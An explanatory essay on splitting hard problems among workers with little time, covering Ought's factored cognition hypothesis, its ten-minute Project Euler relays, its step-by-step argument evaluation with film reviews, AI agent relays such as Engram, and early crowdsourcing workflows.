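# Splitting hard problems among workers with little time: experiments with people and AI agents

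## The question and how to measure it

Task decomposition means splitting a large problem into smaller pieces that different workers can do. Firms, laboratories and software projects all depend on it. For example, the people who design a car's steering need to know little about its battery. But in most such cases, each worker has months or years to learn the job, knows what the whole is for, and can ask a colleague. A small line of research has looked at what happens when workers lack these advantages. Can many people solve a problem that would take one capable person a day if each has ten minutes, has never seen the problem before, and leaves for good when the time is up?

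Researchers first tried splitting hard problems among people and later among language models, so "worker" here means one person or one run of a model that does part of a larger task. The per-worker budget is the limit at which one worker must stop, measured in minutes for people and usually in steps or tokens for language models. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, each roughly a short word.

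### Where the question comes from

The question grew out of AI safety. In the 2010s Paul Christiano, a researcher in that field, proposed a way to build an AI system that would be both very capable and trustworthy. The process starts with a person who thinks for a short time. A model learns to imitate what she does in that time. She then gets many copies of the model, so that she can break a hard question into easier ones and hand them out. The group should be able to answer questions that she could not answer alone. Next, a new model learns to imitate the whole group and replaces the old copies, and the process repeats. Christiano called the grouping step amplification and the imitation step distillation.

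The working time is short for a practical reason, which is that researchers can record thousands of people working for ten minutes each but hardly anyone working for ten years. Splitting the work into short pieces also lets an overseer follow it by reading the messages that workers exchange in plain English. Readers of the proposal disagreed about whether each worker needed good values or only had to make an honest effort on its question.

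Either way, the assembled system has to be about as capable as systems that developers train by other means. If splitting the work reduces capability too much, developers will have a strong reason to build something else, perhaps something less safe. Ought, a nonprofit research lab, studied this part of the problem. In its strong form, Ought's factored cognition hypothesis is that any cognitive task can be done by recursively splitting it into self-contained subtasks, each small enough for about ten minutes' work. A worker can do a self-contained subtask without knowing the larger task, so someone helping with a hard physics problem would not need to know that the problem was about physics.

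Workers who each have little time face a much harsher constraint than ordinary teams do. The hypothesis that hard problems can be split among them is hard to refute, because when a team fails, there may be no good split, or its workers may have missed it. It is more useful to ask how much extra work splitting adds, and on which tasks.

### Shlegeris's game

In 2017 the programmer Buck Shlegeris turned Christiano's idea into a game. The first player receives an email with a hard programming problem and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will get. New players continue in the same way until someone solves the problem. His example, from a website of mathematical programming puzzles called Project Euler, was to find the smallest cube with exactly five arrangements of its digits that are cubes. He did not know how to solve it. He expected to get little done in ten minutes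 but gave himself a 75% chance of solving it in five hours.

Shlegeris imagined that players would keep a list of jobs at the top of the email. The first player might name three possible approaches. The next three would each investigate one approach and write a summary. The fifth would read the summaries, pick the most promising approach, and add an instruction for what to do if it failed. Some players might spend their whole turn condensing old notes for later players.

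He also guessed how well particular tasks could be split. He expected the visible part of an app to be easy to divide because the steps come in an obvious order. Splitting it would take less than twice the usual work, he estimated, though the figure would rise if the previous programmer had a very different style. He thought translating a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French without translation tools was probably impossible in ten-minute turns, however many copies of himself he had. He admitted that this example was unfair, since the translation would take him a long time anyway. He expected ten-second turns to be hopeless and two-week turns to be fairly comfortable.

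The cube puzzle has a weakness as a test, because a single idea is enough to solve it. Anyone who thinks of sorting the digits of each cube and looking for five cubes with the same sorted string needs only a few lines of code. A chain of thirty strangers has thirty chances to include such a person, so a success might be due more to who happened to take part than to dividing the work. Ought ran a version of the game the next year, and its players solved few of the puzzles.

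### Relay, tree and workflow

Shlegeris's game is a relay, in which workers take turns on the same task and each continues from where the last stopped. For example, a historian might want to know whether a woman who left 200 letters ever saw her sister again after 1910. The first worker reads until her time is up, then leaves a note that she found no answer in letters 1 to 20, but that letter 14 mentions a planned visit to Leeds. The next worker starts at letter 21 and watches for mentions of Leeds. This transfer of unfinished work is called a handoff, and its bandwidth is the amount of information it can carry. The next worker might get only the files, or as much as a full record of everything the previous workers did.

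In a tree decomposition, by contrast, the first worker reads none of the letters. She sends out ten questions of the form "Do letters 1 to 20 place the writer and her sister in the same town?" and works out an answer from the replies. Anyone who finds twenty letters too many splits the batch again. The workers can all start at once, and nobody has to read through a predecessor's notes. But whoever reads letter 63 has never heard of the plan to visit Leeds and may miss the line that confirms it. The number of workers also grows quickly. If every worker asks five questions and the splitting goes four levels down, the tree has 781 workers, who spend a total of 130 hours at ten minutes each.

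In a fixed workflow, a planner sets the stages before the work begins, and every letter passes through the same stages. One worker marks each mention of the sister, a second finds the date and place, and a third checks the second's work. Each job is a microtask, a piece of work lasting seconds or minutes. The workers don't decide how to split the problem, because the planner has already done that, with as much time as she liked and a view of the whole problem. An experimenter who leaves out the planner's hours will underestimate the labor the workflow required.

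### The arithmetic of slowdown

Slowdown is the total work a group does divided by the work one uninterrupted worker would need. Shlegeris's guess about apps was that slowdown would stay below 2.

A simple sum shows why the figure can vary so much. Let T be the per-worker budget. Each worker first pays an orientation cost r, the time it takes to understand the task and what others have already done, and at the end spends w on notes for the next person. That leaves T − r − w for useful work, and the slowdown is roughly T divided by that remainder. Here is an invented job that needs 60 minutes of useful work, with T at 10 minutes and w at 1:

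| Orientation cost r | Useful minutes per worker | Workers needed | Total minutes | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 120 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 200 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 1 | 60 | 600 | 10 |
| 9 | 0 | no number suffices | – | – |

Doubling r from 4 to 8 makes the job take five times as long, and raising it to 9 makes the job impossible. If r stays at 8 but each worker has 20 minutes, six workers finish in 120 minutes and slowdown drops from 10 to 2. This fits Shlegeris's sense that turns of seconds are hopeless and turns of weeks are fine. Better notes can also save more time than they take to write. In a 10-minute turn, spending a second minute on notes raises the useful time from one minute to four if it brings r down from 8 to 4.

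The table's largest omission is that r grows as notes pile up and each new worker has more to read. Suppose r starts at 4 minutes and each handoff adds 12 seconds of reading. The job then takes 19 workers instead of 12. If each handoff adds 15 seconds, the job never gets done, because the twentieth worker has only 15 seconds of useful time and the twenty-first has none. By then the chain has completed 52.5 of the 60 minutes of work. A worker who spends a turn shortening the notes may therefore make it possible to finish the job, even without adding anything to the solution.

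The calculation also assumes that all useful minutes are equal. Some steps may need twenty unbroken minutes of thought, and four workers with five minutes each cannot do them. An early mistake can waste the turns of all later workers, though a newcomer may also catch an error that its author has repeatedly missed. The calculation also leaves out the time the lone worker takes to read the problem once. Including it would lower the slowdown in the first row from 2 to about 1.9.

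### The decomposed time horizon

The same ideas appear in arguments about how to measure AI systems. A common measure comes from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. METR does not count work that splits trivially as one long task, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

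Many real projects lie between these two. In a 2026 online exchange about very large software tasks that AI agents had completed, one participant argued that measuring the tasks by human working time was misleading. If a developer can pay for unlimited AI labour, he suggested, the better measure is the T at which an unlimited number of people could do the job if each worked on it for only T hours. Suppose the job is to rebuild an existing program so that it passes a set of tests, and the original is available to consult. A newcomer can pick one failing test, look up how the original behaves, write the missing piece and rerun the tests. A large team of people who barely know the project could finish it that way, though with many errors in whatever the tests did not cover. By this measure, a project that takes months or a year of human work might have a horizon of a few days or a week.

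The other participant broadly agreed and made the measure more exact. An AI has a decomposed time horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a team whose members each leave after a week, with total labour capped at about 100 times what the task would normally need. The cap limits slowdown, since without one a team could count as successful however much labour it wasted. In the invented job above, a slowdown of 100 would leave each worker six useful seconds out of ten minutes.

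He cautioned that AI agents may become unusually good at leaving notes and at picking up the state of a project from them, which would make a team of constantly replaced people a poor stand-in. The new measure also makes it harder to infer practical effects from a number, because even a short decomposed horizon might matter a great deal. He thought an AI at one week on this scale could speed up AI research considerably, while one week on the ordinary scale would matter much less.

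Nobody knows how finely most work can be divided. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tentatively guessed that most tasks would split into eight-hour pieces. If so, an AI that can do eight hours' work could, with a coordinator, complete far longer projects. This is a much weaker claim than Ought's, which allows ten minutes per piece.

Single agents can already do some work that would take a person more than eight hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish test tasks that take a person about a working week, though most of the human times behind that figure are estimates. Agents find everyday work harder. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided.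 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found that the time horizon extrapolated from the test results was 33 times the horizon on OpenAI's internal work, both at 80% reliability. Test tasks are self-contained and well specified, which lets a stranger start quickly, so success on them may also overstate how well ordinary work can be split among workers.

### What a fair test holds equal

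Sixty workers with ten minutes each work for ten hours in total, so a lone worker should have ten hours too. This is called a matched budget. It proves little if the sixty beat one person who had only one hour. When luck matters, as in the cube puzzle, it is also useful to compare the relay with the best answer from sixty workers who each start from scratch and work separately. If the relay does no better, the handoffs have added nothing. Failures have to count as well, because an average slowdown over solved problems leaves out the problems on which splitting did the most damage.

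The lone worker and the team also need access to the same information. If the lone worker can run the tests or consult the original program, the team must be able to do so too. Individual members can see less, since limiting what each one sees is often the point of the experiment.

Skill is the hardest to equalise, because people differ so much in speed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If one set of people works in the relay and a different person works alone, a measured slowdown of 2 could therefore be due entirely to differences in skill. The same person can't do a puzzle both ways, because they would remember the answer. Experimenters have to assign people at random and recruit enough of them for the differences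 to average out. Experiments with language models can avoid this problem, because a model that keeps no memory between runs can serve as both the lone worker and every member of the team.

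## Ten-minute programming relays

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers played a version of Shlegeris's game for Ought. Ben Goldhaber led the experiment and wrote a small web app for it called Relay. On each turn, a player got a Project Euler puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, the document and code went to someone new to that puzzle. The chain finished when a player's program produced the right answer, which the Project Euler website checks automatically.

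One of the puzzles asks how many different ways 100 can be written as a sum of two or more positive whole numbers. Solving puzzles like this takes some mathematical insight and a working program. Ought expected one of its players to take 20 to 90 minutes alone, and the relay to be substantially slower.

The rules were looser than the conditions in Ought's hypothesis. Players could read everything that earlier players had left, and nobody had to cut the puzzle into self-contained subtasks. In a progress report that December, Ought (2018) explained that it wanted to see what strategies people would come up with when the software did not force them to divide the work into a tree. The relay therefore tested only one part of the hypothesis, whether people can make progress on a hard problem in ten minutes when they can look at all of it.

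### Four puzzles out of forty

The volunteers began 40 puzzles and solved four. They worked for 48 hours, or about 288 turns, and 25 of the puzzles had chains of more than five people. Ought's December report gives slightly lower totals of 98 people and 281 turns, but the same number of solutions.

Ought also estimated how long some of the puzzles would take one person. Here are the four that players solved and the one with the longest chain, in minutes:

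| Puzzle | Relay | One person (estimate) | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 30 | 27 | 1.1 |
| Counting Summations | 40 | 24 | 1.7 |
| Reversible Numbers | 70 | 30 | 2.3 |
| Palindromic Sums | 100 | 60 | 1.7 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 410 | 80 | 5.1 and still unsolved |

The four solved puzzles took 240 minutes by relay, 1.7 times the estimated 141 minutes for one person working alone. That would mean players lost about four minutes of each ten-minute turn to reading and writing notes, which is surprisingly little for strangers.

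But those four puzzles account for just 24 of the 288 turns, and the figure leaves out every chain that failed. The Pandigital chain took 41 turns and produced no answer. Including it raises the total time for the same four solutions to 650 minutes, or 4.6 times the solo estimate. Dividing all 48 hours by the 141-minute solo estimate gives a slowdown of about 20. That figure is unfair to the relay, because it counts time spent on puzzles that players dropped early and might have solved with more turns. The data are consistent with almost any slowdown in between, and for some puzzles no number of ten-minute turns may be enough.

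The solo times are uncertain too. Ought pointed out that not every volunteer could have solved these puzzles alone, so a fair solo test would have included some failures. The relay times also seem to count every turn as a full ten minutes. The third player on Prize Strings may have finished early, in which case the relay could have beaten the estimate.

Prize Strings suits a relay unusually well. A school withholds a prize from any child who is late more than once or absent three days in a row, and the puzzle asks how many 30-day attendance records qualify for the prize. A program can work through the days one at a time and keep six counts, one for each combination of days late so far (zero or one) and current consecutive absences (zero, one or two). Anyone who takes over such a program only has to learn what the six counts mean. Three players solved the puzzle, each building quickly on the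 previous player's work.

### One wrong line in a chain of 41

The puzzle Pandigital Step Numbers went much worse. In a step number, neighbouring digits differ by one, as in 45656. A pandigital number contains all ten digits. Players had to find how many numbers below 10^40 are both. Their program kept track of which digits a number had already used, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The mistake was still there when the forty-first and last player stopped. Ought thinks it probably contributed to the failure.

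Nearly seven hours went into this puzzle, about a seventh of the whole experiment. To find the faulty line, someone had to understand both the puzzle and other people's code well enough to notice the mismatch, and ten minutes is a short time for that. A small test might have exposed the mistake sooner. Exactly one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, but a program with this mistake would find none because it would never record the leading 9.

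The Project Euler website shows only whether the final answer is right, so players couldn't tell from it where they had gone wrong or how close they were. Another puzzle, A Scoop of Blancmange, counts as unsolved because the final answer, after 13 attempts, was off by 0.00000001.

Bugs are a particular problem when players don't know each other. A programmer working alone remembers which parts of her code she has checked, but a relay player must either trust the code she inherits or spend much of her turn testing it. Ought found that players had trouble being confident in strangers' code, and that earlier players had sometimes introduced bugs.

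### Ten pages to read in ten minutes

One player later wrote in an online comment that the experience felt like returning to their own project after a break, but with added time pressure. Without good notes on what to do next, the player had to spend time and effort working out what had already happened.

On some puzzles, this player could understand the work so far quickly enough to add to it. On others, the turn began with a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, reading the puzzle and the notes took the full ten minutes, which left no time even to rephrase the notes for the next person. A chain in that state can recover only if someone is willing to cut notes without having finished reading them.

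Players tried to fix this. In the early rounds, some began to label their notes with square brackets and strikethroughs so that later players could tell which parts to skip. The document for a puzzle about triples of prime numbers had become a mess, and players spent some of the later turns cleaning it up and writing out next steps. A commenter afterwards suggested that every few turns one player should only organise. He reasoned that someone who expects to write code will read for a while, get frustrated and start tidying only when much of the turn has gone. The player replied that people had come up with this plan during the experiment and written it into at least one of the documents. Ought never tested it as a rule.

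Ought observed that a group does better when its members try to make the next player's job easier instead of getting as far as they can themselves, but people usually needed several attempts to get a feel for this. Most of them never had several attempts at any one puzzle, and the 103 volunteers took 288 turns in total, an average of fewer than three each. Since a small number of players did much of the work, many of the others probably left before they had learned how to play.

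### Clear next steps

The same player made the most progress when the notes contained a specific task. For one puzzle about primes, the next step was to write a fast primality test, which is code that quickly checks whether a number is prime. A player could do this in ten minutes without understanding the full puzzle. Whoever writes the test can check it against a list of known primes, and the next player can use it without reading the code. This makes it a self-contained subtask in Ought's sense, and the players found it without a rule requiring them to look for one.

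This doesn't always work, as the player also noted. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, and the players in the Pandigital chain didn't have time for that.

Goldhaber came away with similar ideas about how to design the software and the strategies. He wanted each player to be able to hide whatever the next one did not need, in the way that outlining programs fold away the details under a heading. He also thought a team should decide early what each part of the work has to hand back. That makes the job simpler for whoever does it, and it makes the results easier to combine. In its December report, Ought listed some habits that had seemed helpful:

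- restating the problem in simpler terms for the next player
- writing tests for parts of the solution
- keeping a task list that separates jobs ready to start from jobs that are still too vague

All of this is based on impressions. Ought did not publish success rates for chains with and without a clear next step, and it said it had not yet learned anything substantial about which strategies were best.

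### Why Ought drew no firm conclusion

Ought's main conclusion was that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient at Project Euler puzzles than one person working normally. It said "probably" because it had made no rigorous comparison, such as timing similar volunteers working alone under the same conditions. With practice, players might also have found better ways to divide puzzles and coordinate.

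Each puzzle also got little time, an average of about 72 minutes, because the 288 turns were divided among 40 puzzles. Ought had expected a lone player to need up to 90 minutes and a relay to need substantially more, so even a relay that worked well would have left many of these puzzles unfinished. Asked what the experiment had shown about the larger question, Goldhaber said there wasn't much to conclude. He couldn't tell whether the failures came from the choice of puzzles, the make-up of the teams, the software or something else.

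In December 2018 Ought was already running new relays with regular teams to deal with some of these problems, but it seems never to have published the results. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) doesn't mention them, and explains that in March the lab had switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of answers.

A more decisive rerun would randomly assign people to three arrangements, each with a total of three hours per puzzle: one person working alone, 18 people taking ten-minute turns, and 18 people each spending ten minutes on the puzzle from scratch. Even one trial of each arrangement on 20 puzzles would take 180 hours, nearly four times what Ought's volunteers gave.

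Varying the turn length would be most informative. If reading is the main obstacle, a twenty-minute turn should achieve more than twice as much as a ten-minute one, but the extra time should help much less if the players lack the right idea. The experimenters could then vary the handoff by passing on only the code, limiting the notes to one page or making every fifth player an editor. They could also compare practised teams with strangers, or plant the same bug in half of the chains and measure how long it lasted.

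### Later relays

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Ought's experiment, with people or with language models, though several studies come near it.

The closest experiment with programmers is *A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming* (Aghayi and LaToza, 2022). In microtask programming, developers get short, self-contained jobs through a specialised programming environment, so this is a fixed workflow and not a relay. *Cumulative improvements in iterated problem solving* (Edmiston, Derex and Lupyan, 2018) did use a relay, but for a computer game in which students combined objects to discover tools. There were 42 chains of four students, and each student had 25 minutes. Every new player inherited recipes for the earlier tools but had to rebuild the tools, which took 8.2 minutes on average, about a third of the turn. Later players still finished with more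 tools than earlier ones. The game suits a relay better than a Project Euler puzzle does, because the inherited recipes always work and every small discovery counts.

An online analysis of a related experiment with the same game compared teams that each had 50 minutes of total labour, a comparison at equal labour that Ought lacked. Two people working one after the other found about as many tools as one person working alone or two people working side by side, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

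*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest equivalent with language models, a system called Engram that designs algorithms using a sequence of agents. Each agent starts with an empty context, reads a digest of what its predecessors tried and learned, runs its own experiments, and adds a summary for the next agent. It can also consult an archive of the full records. One test task was to copy data between cloud regions as cheaply as possible. Engram's best designs cost $662 on average over ten runs, compared with $706 for a system of four agents that shared nothing, and both systems could test 100 designs per run. The best human design cost $626.

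*Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research* (2026), an account of Engram by one of its developers, describes one chain of agents that began with a design costing $772. The next agent tried to restate the task as a different kind of mathematical problem, and the cost rose to $1,104. The agent after that made no progress and reported that it saw no opportunities. The idea might have been dropped after these two turns, but a fresh agent read in the digest why it had seemed worth trying and got a simplified version to work, at $644.

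But Engram's turns are much less restrictive than Ought's. An agent mostly decides for itself when to stop, and it learns the cost of each design, while Ought's players learned only whether their answer was right. The comparison with agents that share nothing suggests that good notes help, but it doesn't show how much very short turns hurt, because no agent was forced to take one.

Researchers would need different puzzles to repeat Ought's experiment with today's models. The five in the table are all among the first 200 on the Project Euler website, and their solutions are easy to find online. *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks* (Adikari and Herath, 2026) tested three inexpensive models on 992 of the site's first 1,000 puzzles, with instructions not to revise their first attempt. The best combination of model, coding tool and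 prompt solved 144 of the first 200 but only six of the last 200. The later puzzles are harder, and the models are less likely to have seen their solutions in training.

Stronger models do far better on new puzzles. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) analysed 3,840 attempts at 50 recent puzzles. As of April 2026, the best models had an even chance of solving puzzles that took the fastest people about 2.5 to 4.3 hours. That figure had been doubling about every 75 days, and if that pace held, it would be roughly eight times higher by December. A relay of such models would be a real test only if each had far fewer tokens than it needed to solve the puzzle alone, or if the puzzles were beyond any single model.

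Holmes and Schmitt also divided all the tokens a model used on a puzzle, including those in failed attempts, by the number of correct answers. This measure would suit a rerun. Including failed attempts matters because the median failed attempt used about 2.5 times as many tokens as the median successful one. Ought's relay took 12 hours of work per solved puzzle when its failed attempts are included in the same way.

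## Judging an argument one step at a time

In March 2019, Ought began asking participants to check answers that someone else had produced, rather than produce solutions themselves as its relay players had. This approach is called factored evaluation. For example, if the task is to list the nouns in a sentence, participants decide which of two proposed lists is better, instead of dividing up the work of making one. If that decision is too hard for one person, they divide it up.

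Ought had several reasons for the change. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. If an expert or an AI system can already give good answers, there is little point in rebuilding them from small pieces. Ought had also found that producing anything interesting took an enormous tree of subtasks. It considered letting experts answer whole branches and expanding only those that an opponent thought he could show to be wrong, but that would have made the exercise mostly about checking anyway. Finally, a model that imitates people imperfectly needs training data that shows which of its departures from their behavior are bad. Judgments between two answers provide this information, which examples of good work lack.

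### A judge who never reads the review

In the 2019 experiments, a judge had to say what the author of a music review thought of the album. She could read at most 650 characters, roughly 100 words, so she never saw the whole review. Two experts who had read it each offered her an answer. One was honest, and the other was trying to make her accept a plausible wrong answer. Neither could misquote the review or lie about where a quotation appeared in it. She could ask up to six questions before choosing.

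Both experts answered each question, and a new judge then had to decide which expert to believe. The new judge worked under the same limits and could also ask questions. The process stopped only when a judge chose without asking any. If every judge asked all six questions and the process continued for three levels below the first judge, one album review would require 259 judges.

The real trees were smaller but still became unmanageable. One ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and never produced an answer to the top-level question. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single path down the tree and concede the rest. That kept the work manageable but required the honest expert to know which path led to the lie.

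Ought had hoped that good ways of questioning would emerge as people tried to win, but players mostly found tactics that suited the rules of this game and the style of music reviews. Even skilled judges made careless mistakes, so Ought planned to give each subtask to several people and combine their verdicts. By October 2019 it had not shown that the method worked reliably. One strategy it had tried was making the experts first write out their whole argument in a standard format, so the judges only had to check it. The next experiment took much the same approach.

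### 49 arguments about film reviews

Ought published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert, always an Ought employee, read a film review from the Roger Ebert collection and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true, or equally confident that it was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims that were each supported by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

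Each judge saw only one step. Most steps consisted of one subclaim with up to 200 characters of quotations for it and 200 against, and the judge gave the probability that the subclaim was true. For the top step, a judge saw the main claim and the subclaims, and had to assume that the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. The judges could not ask questions, and the experts, who had read everything, had already decided how to split the argument. In that respect the experiment was closer to a fixed workflow than to the open-ended questioning of the year before.

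Ought also tested two simpler versions of each argument. At depth 0 judges saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they saw the claim with quotations but no subclaims. The full version, depth 2, had 4.2 steps on average. The analysis covers 2,722 judgments and 49 argument trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted. Ought cared most about precision because its priority was to avoid approving false claims.

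| Depth | What a judge saw | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 1 | The claim and quotations | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 2 | One step of the full argument | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

The first row is a reason to read the others with caution. Those judges had no evidence, and when they had to guess true or false they were right about 20 of the 51 claims. They still get perfect precision and an accuracy above one half, because Ought chose the passing mark after seeing the data. The mark it chose for depth 0 accepts only two claims, both of which happened to be true, and rejecting every claim would already have given an accuracy of 0.51.

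A step passes if the group's median judgment, lowest judgment, or another chosen measure reaches a set threshold. Ought fitted both the measure and the threshold separately at each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 0.8. Other settings at depth 2 gave accuracy from 0.55 to 0.67. With the median judgment and a threshold of 75%, accuracy was 0.55 and precision was 0.60, so judges who saw a full argument scored no better than those who saw none. The choice of settings mattered so much because people disagreed widely about the same step.

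Some information about the reviews did reach the judges. At the fitted settings, depth 2 classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, about seven more than an accuracy of 0.55 would give. That is only about two more than depth 1, and some depth-2 judges had more text to read, so the experiment doesn't show that longer arguments helped. The experts also chose claims they thought a small tree could support well, so claims picked by someone else might have been harder.

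### The price of the weakest-link rule

Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. This weakest-link rule makes sense because one bad step is enough to make a false conclusion look proved. But it also means the judges reject a true claim if they wrongly fail even one of its steps.

Suppose that judges pass a sound step 90% of the time and that their mistakes on different steps are independent. A true claim with 4.2 steps then passes with probability 0.9^4.2, or about 64%. If a false claim of the same length has one unsound step, and judges pass that step 30% of the time, the whole claim passes about 21% of the time. This is lower than 30% because judges sometimes reject one of the sound steps.

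Longer arguments make this much worse. Ought hoped that trees of depth 5 would eventually settle claims about whole collections of books. With the same branching as in the experiment, such a tree would have about 150 steps. If judges passed 90% of sound steps, a true claim would almost never pass. For true claims to pass 64% of the time again, judges would have to pass 99.7% of sound steps.

Using more judges per step would lead to fewer true claims being rejected. If each of five judges passes a sound step 90% of the time, a majority passes it 99% of the time, and the true claim with 4.2 steps is accepted 96% of the time. However, Ought's judges tended to believe what they read. On most steps the average judgment was above 50%, even when the expert considered the claim false, so a majority would often have approved unsound steps as well.

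The best-fitting setting at depth 2 was at the other extreme, using roughly the lowest judgment on each step and a passing mark of 23%. An average tree had 32 judgments, and almost any one of them could get the claim rejected if it fell below that mark. Only 10 of the 24 true claims passed.

The checking also took a lot of reading. At the maximum lengths, the judges of one tree read about 14,000 characters of evidence between them, nearly three times the length of a 5,000-character review. That doesn't count the two experts, who each read the full review. This much reading could still be worthwhile when nobody can check the whole argument alone, which isn't true of a film review.

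### The high-school activists

One of the false claims, in Ought's simplified wording, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said the film was about "slumming brats". A judge who saw only those words could reasonably conclude the characters were teenagers, but the reviewer meant they were immature adults in their twenties.

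Someone with the whole review could work out that the activists were adults from scattered remarks, including one that a member of the group had graduated from college. But the second expert could answer only with quotations, up to 200 characters in total, and no short passage said so. Ought describes the general pattern as a false claim that is more than 60% likely given the quotation alone, but less than 10% likely given the quotation and the full text. A 300-character quotation would sometimes have been enough to correct the claim, but in other cases the evidence was spread over the entire review.

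True claims could fail for the same reason. A reviewer may make clear that a film is good by describing its scenes over a whole paragraph, without praising it in any one sentence, so no short quotation would show this.

Quotations were also a poor way to point out a gap in the logic. Another argument concluded that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that its politics were what excited him. He was in fact excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges missed the gap, and the second expert had no quotation that would expose it. Ought examined nine false claims that had passed at one setting and found that overlooked gaps in the evidence had contributed to eight of them.

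### Knowledge nobody thought to ask for

These judges could at least see a question relevant to the answer. Steve Byrnes, who wrote *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, raised a broader objection in an online discussion of factored cognition, which is that people often contribute things nobody would have known to ask them. For example, someone might sit silently through a meeting until a colleague proposes an idea that she tried last week without success, and then speak up at once. In factored cognition, he argued, she would have presented her report and left before the idea came up.

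Byrnes thinks that much of a person's understanding works this way. A programmer can use the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because she also knows many exceptions. She could not list them all in advance, but they come to mind when she sees a file path or interface code. A worker given only the subtask "Does this code run on a Mac?" never sees the later decision that would have reminded her of an exception. Byrnes called himself cautiously pessimistic about the approach.

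A partial answer is to have workers write down everything they notice, even if no one asked for it. A participant in a related discussion argued that even an hour of general progress, written up in full for the next worker, counts as splitting a problem, though it is probably inefficient. On that view, Byrnes has found a reason splitting is slow but hasn't proved that it fails. But each extra note adds to the time the next worker needs to get oriented, and the writer still has to guess what will matter later.

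Factored evaluation handles this problem better because the experts see the whole text and the whole argument. The honest expert can object whenever something is wrong, without waiting for a question, and the judge only has to recognise a good objection. In the case of the activists, the second expert could have known that they were adults but had no way to say so. Ought proposed letting experts rebut with their own claims, backed by quotations. A rebuttal like "These are adults, and one has finished college" might well have changed the verdict.

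This reply works for checking answers, but it depends on an expert who has enough time, so it doesn't help a group in which everyone has ten minutes and nobody has seen the whole problem. The honest expert must also be able to find the error. Researchers who later ran debates about physics problems found that a dishonest debater could build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong. The honest debater couldn't tell which step contained the mistake, so the judge had only that debater's word that there was one.

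### From human judges to Elicit

Ought had planned to try deeper trees, longer texts and better rebuttals, but it seems never to have published such an experiment. It ended its work on factored evaluation with people at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters and later became an assistant for finding and summarising research papers. Language models, rather than people, now did the small steps. Ought still described Elicit's design as an implementation of factored cognition, because it supervised the reasoning steps and not only the outcome. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) explains how this worked for questions about scientific papers. A developer compared the system's answers with known good ones, found the step that had failed, and split that step further.

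*Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) returned to checking claims one at a time. Its system split a summary into claims, asked a model whether the source supported each one, and multiplied the resulting probabilities. With the version of ChatGPT used, each probability was either 0 or 1, so one claim judged unsupported was enough to reject the summary, as under Ought's weakest-link rule. On a test of whether summaries contained invented details, ChatGPT was right 71.2% of the time when it checked each claim in a separate prompt and 63.3% when it did everything in a single prompt. The stronger GPT-4 gained little from separate checks, scoring 76.2% with them and 75.5% with an ordinary prompt that asked it to reason step by step. Both models are now long out of date.

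Other researchers kept working on debates between two experts before a less informed judge. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that debate could make the judge more accurate, but that researchers had not yet achieved the larger goal of using it to train more accurate models.

In September 2023, Ought announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new company, that most of its staff had moved there, and that it expected to do very little for the next few years (Ought, 2023). Elicit is still in business. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) describes an agent that can search for new studies every week, update a summary and report the changes for a person to review.

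## Writing, sorting and planning by paid online workers

Years before Ought's experiments, other researchers were splitting work among strangers and paying them a few cents at a time. Most of them used Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where anyone can post small jobs. In early 2010 the most common payment there was three cents, for microtasks such as labelling a picture or checking a search result. These jobs don't depend on one another, so the workers don't need to meet. An edited page or an encyclopedia article is harder to split, because each part has to fit the rest.

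### Find, fix, verify

Soylent, an add-on for Microsoft Word, sent a writer's paragraphs to Mechanical Turk for shortening or proofreading. While building it, Bernstein, Little and colleagues found that roughly 30% of the results from open-ended jobs were poor (*Soylent*, 2010). Some workers did too little. Given a paragraph full of errors, one added a single letter to correct one spelling mistake. Others did too much, like the worker who replaced "dominant" with ten synonyms in a row. Proofreaders also made new mistakes, such as cutting the title *Of Mice and Men* to *Of Mice*.

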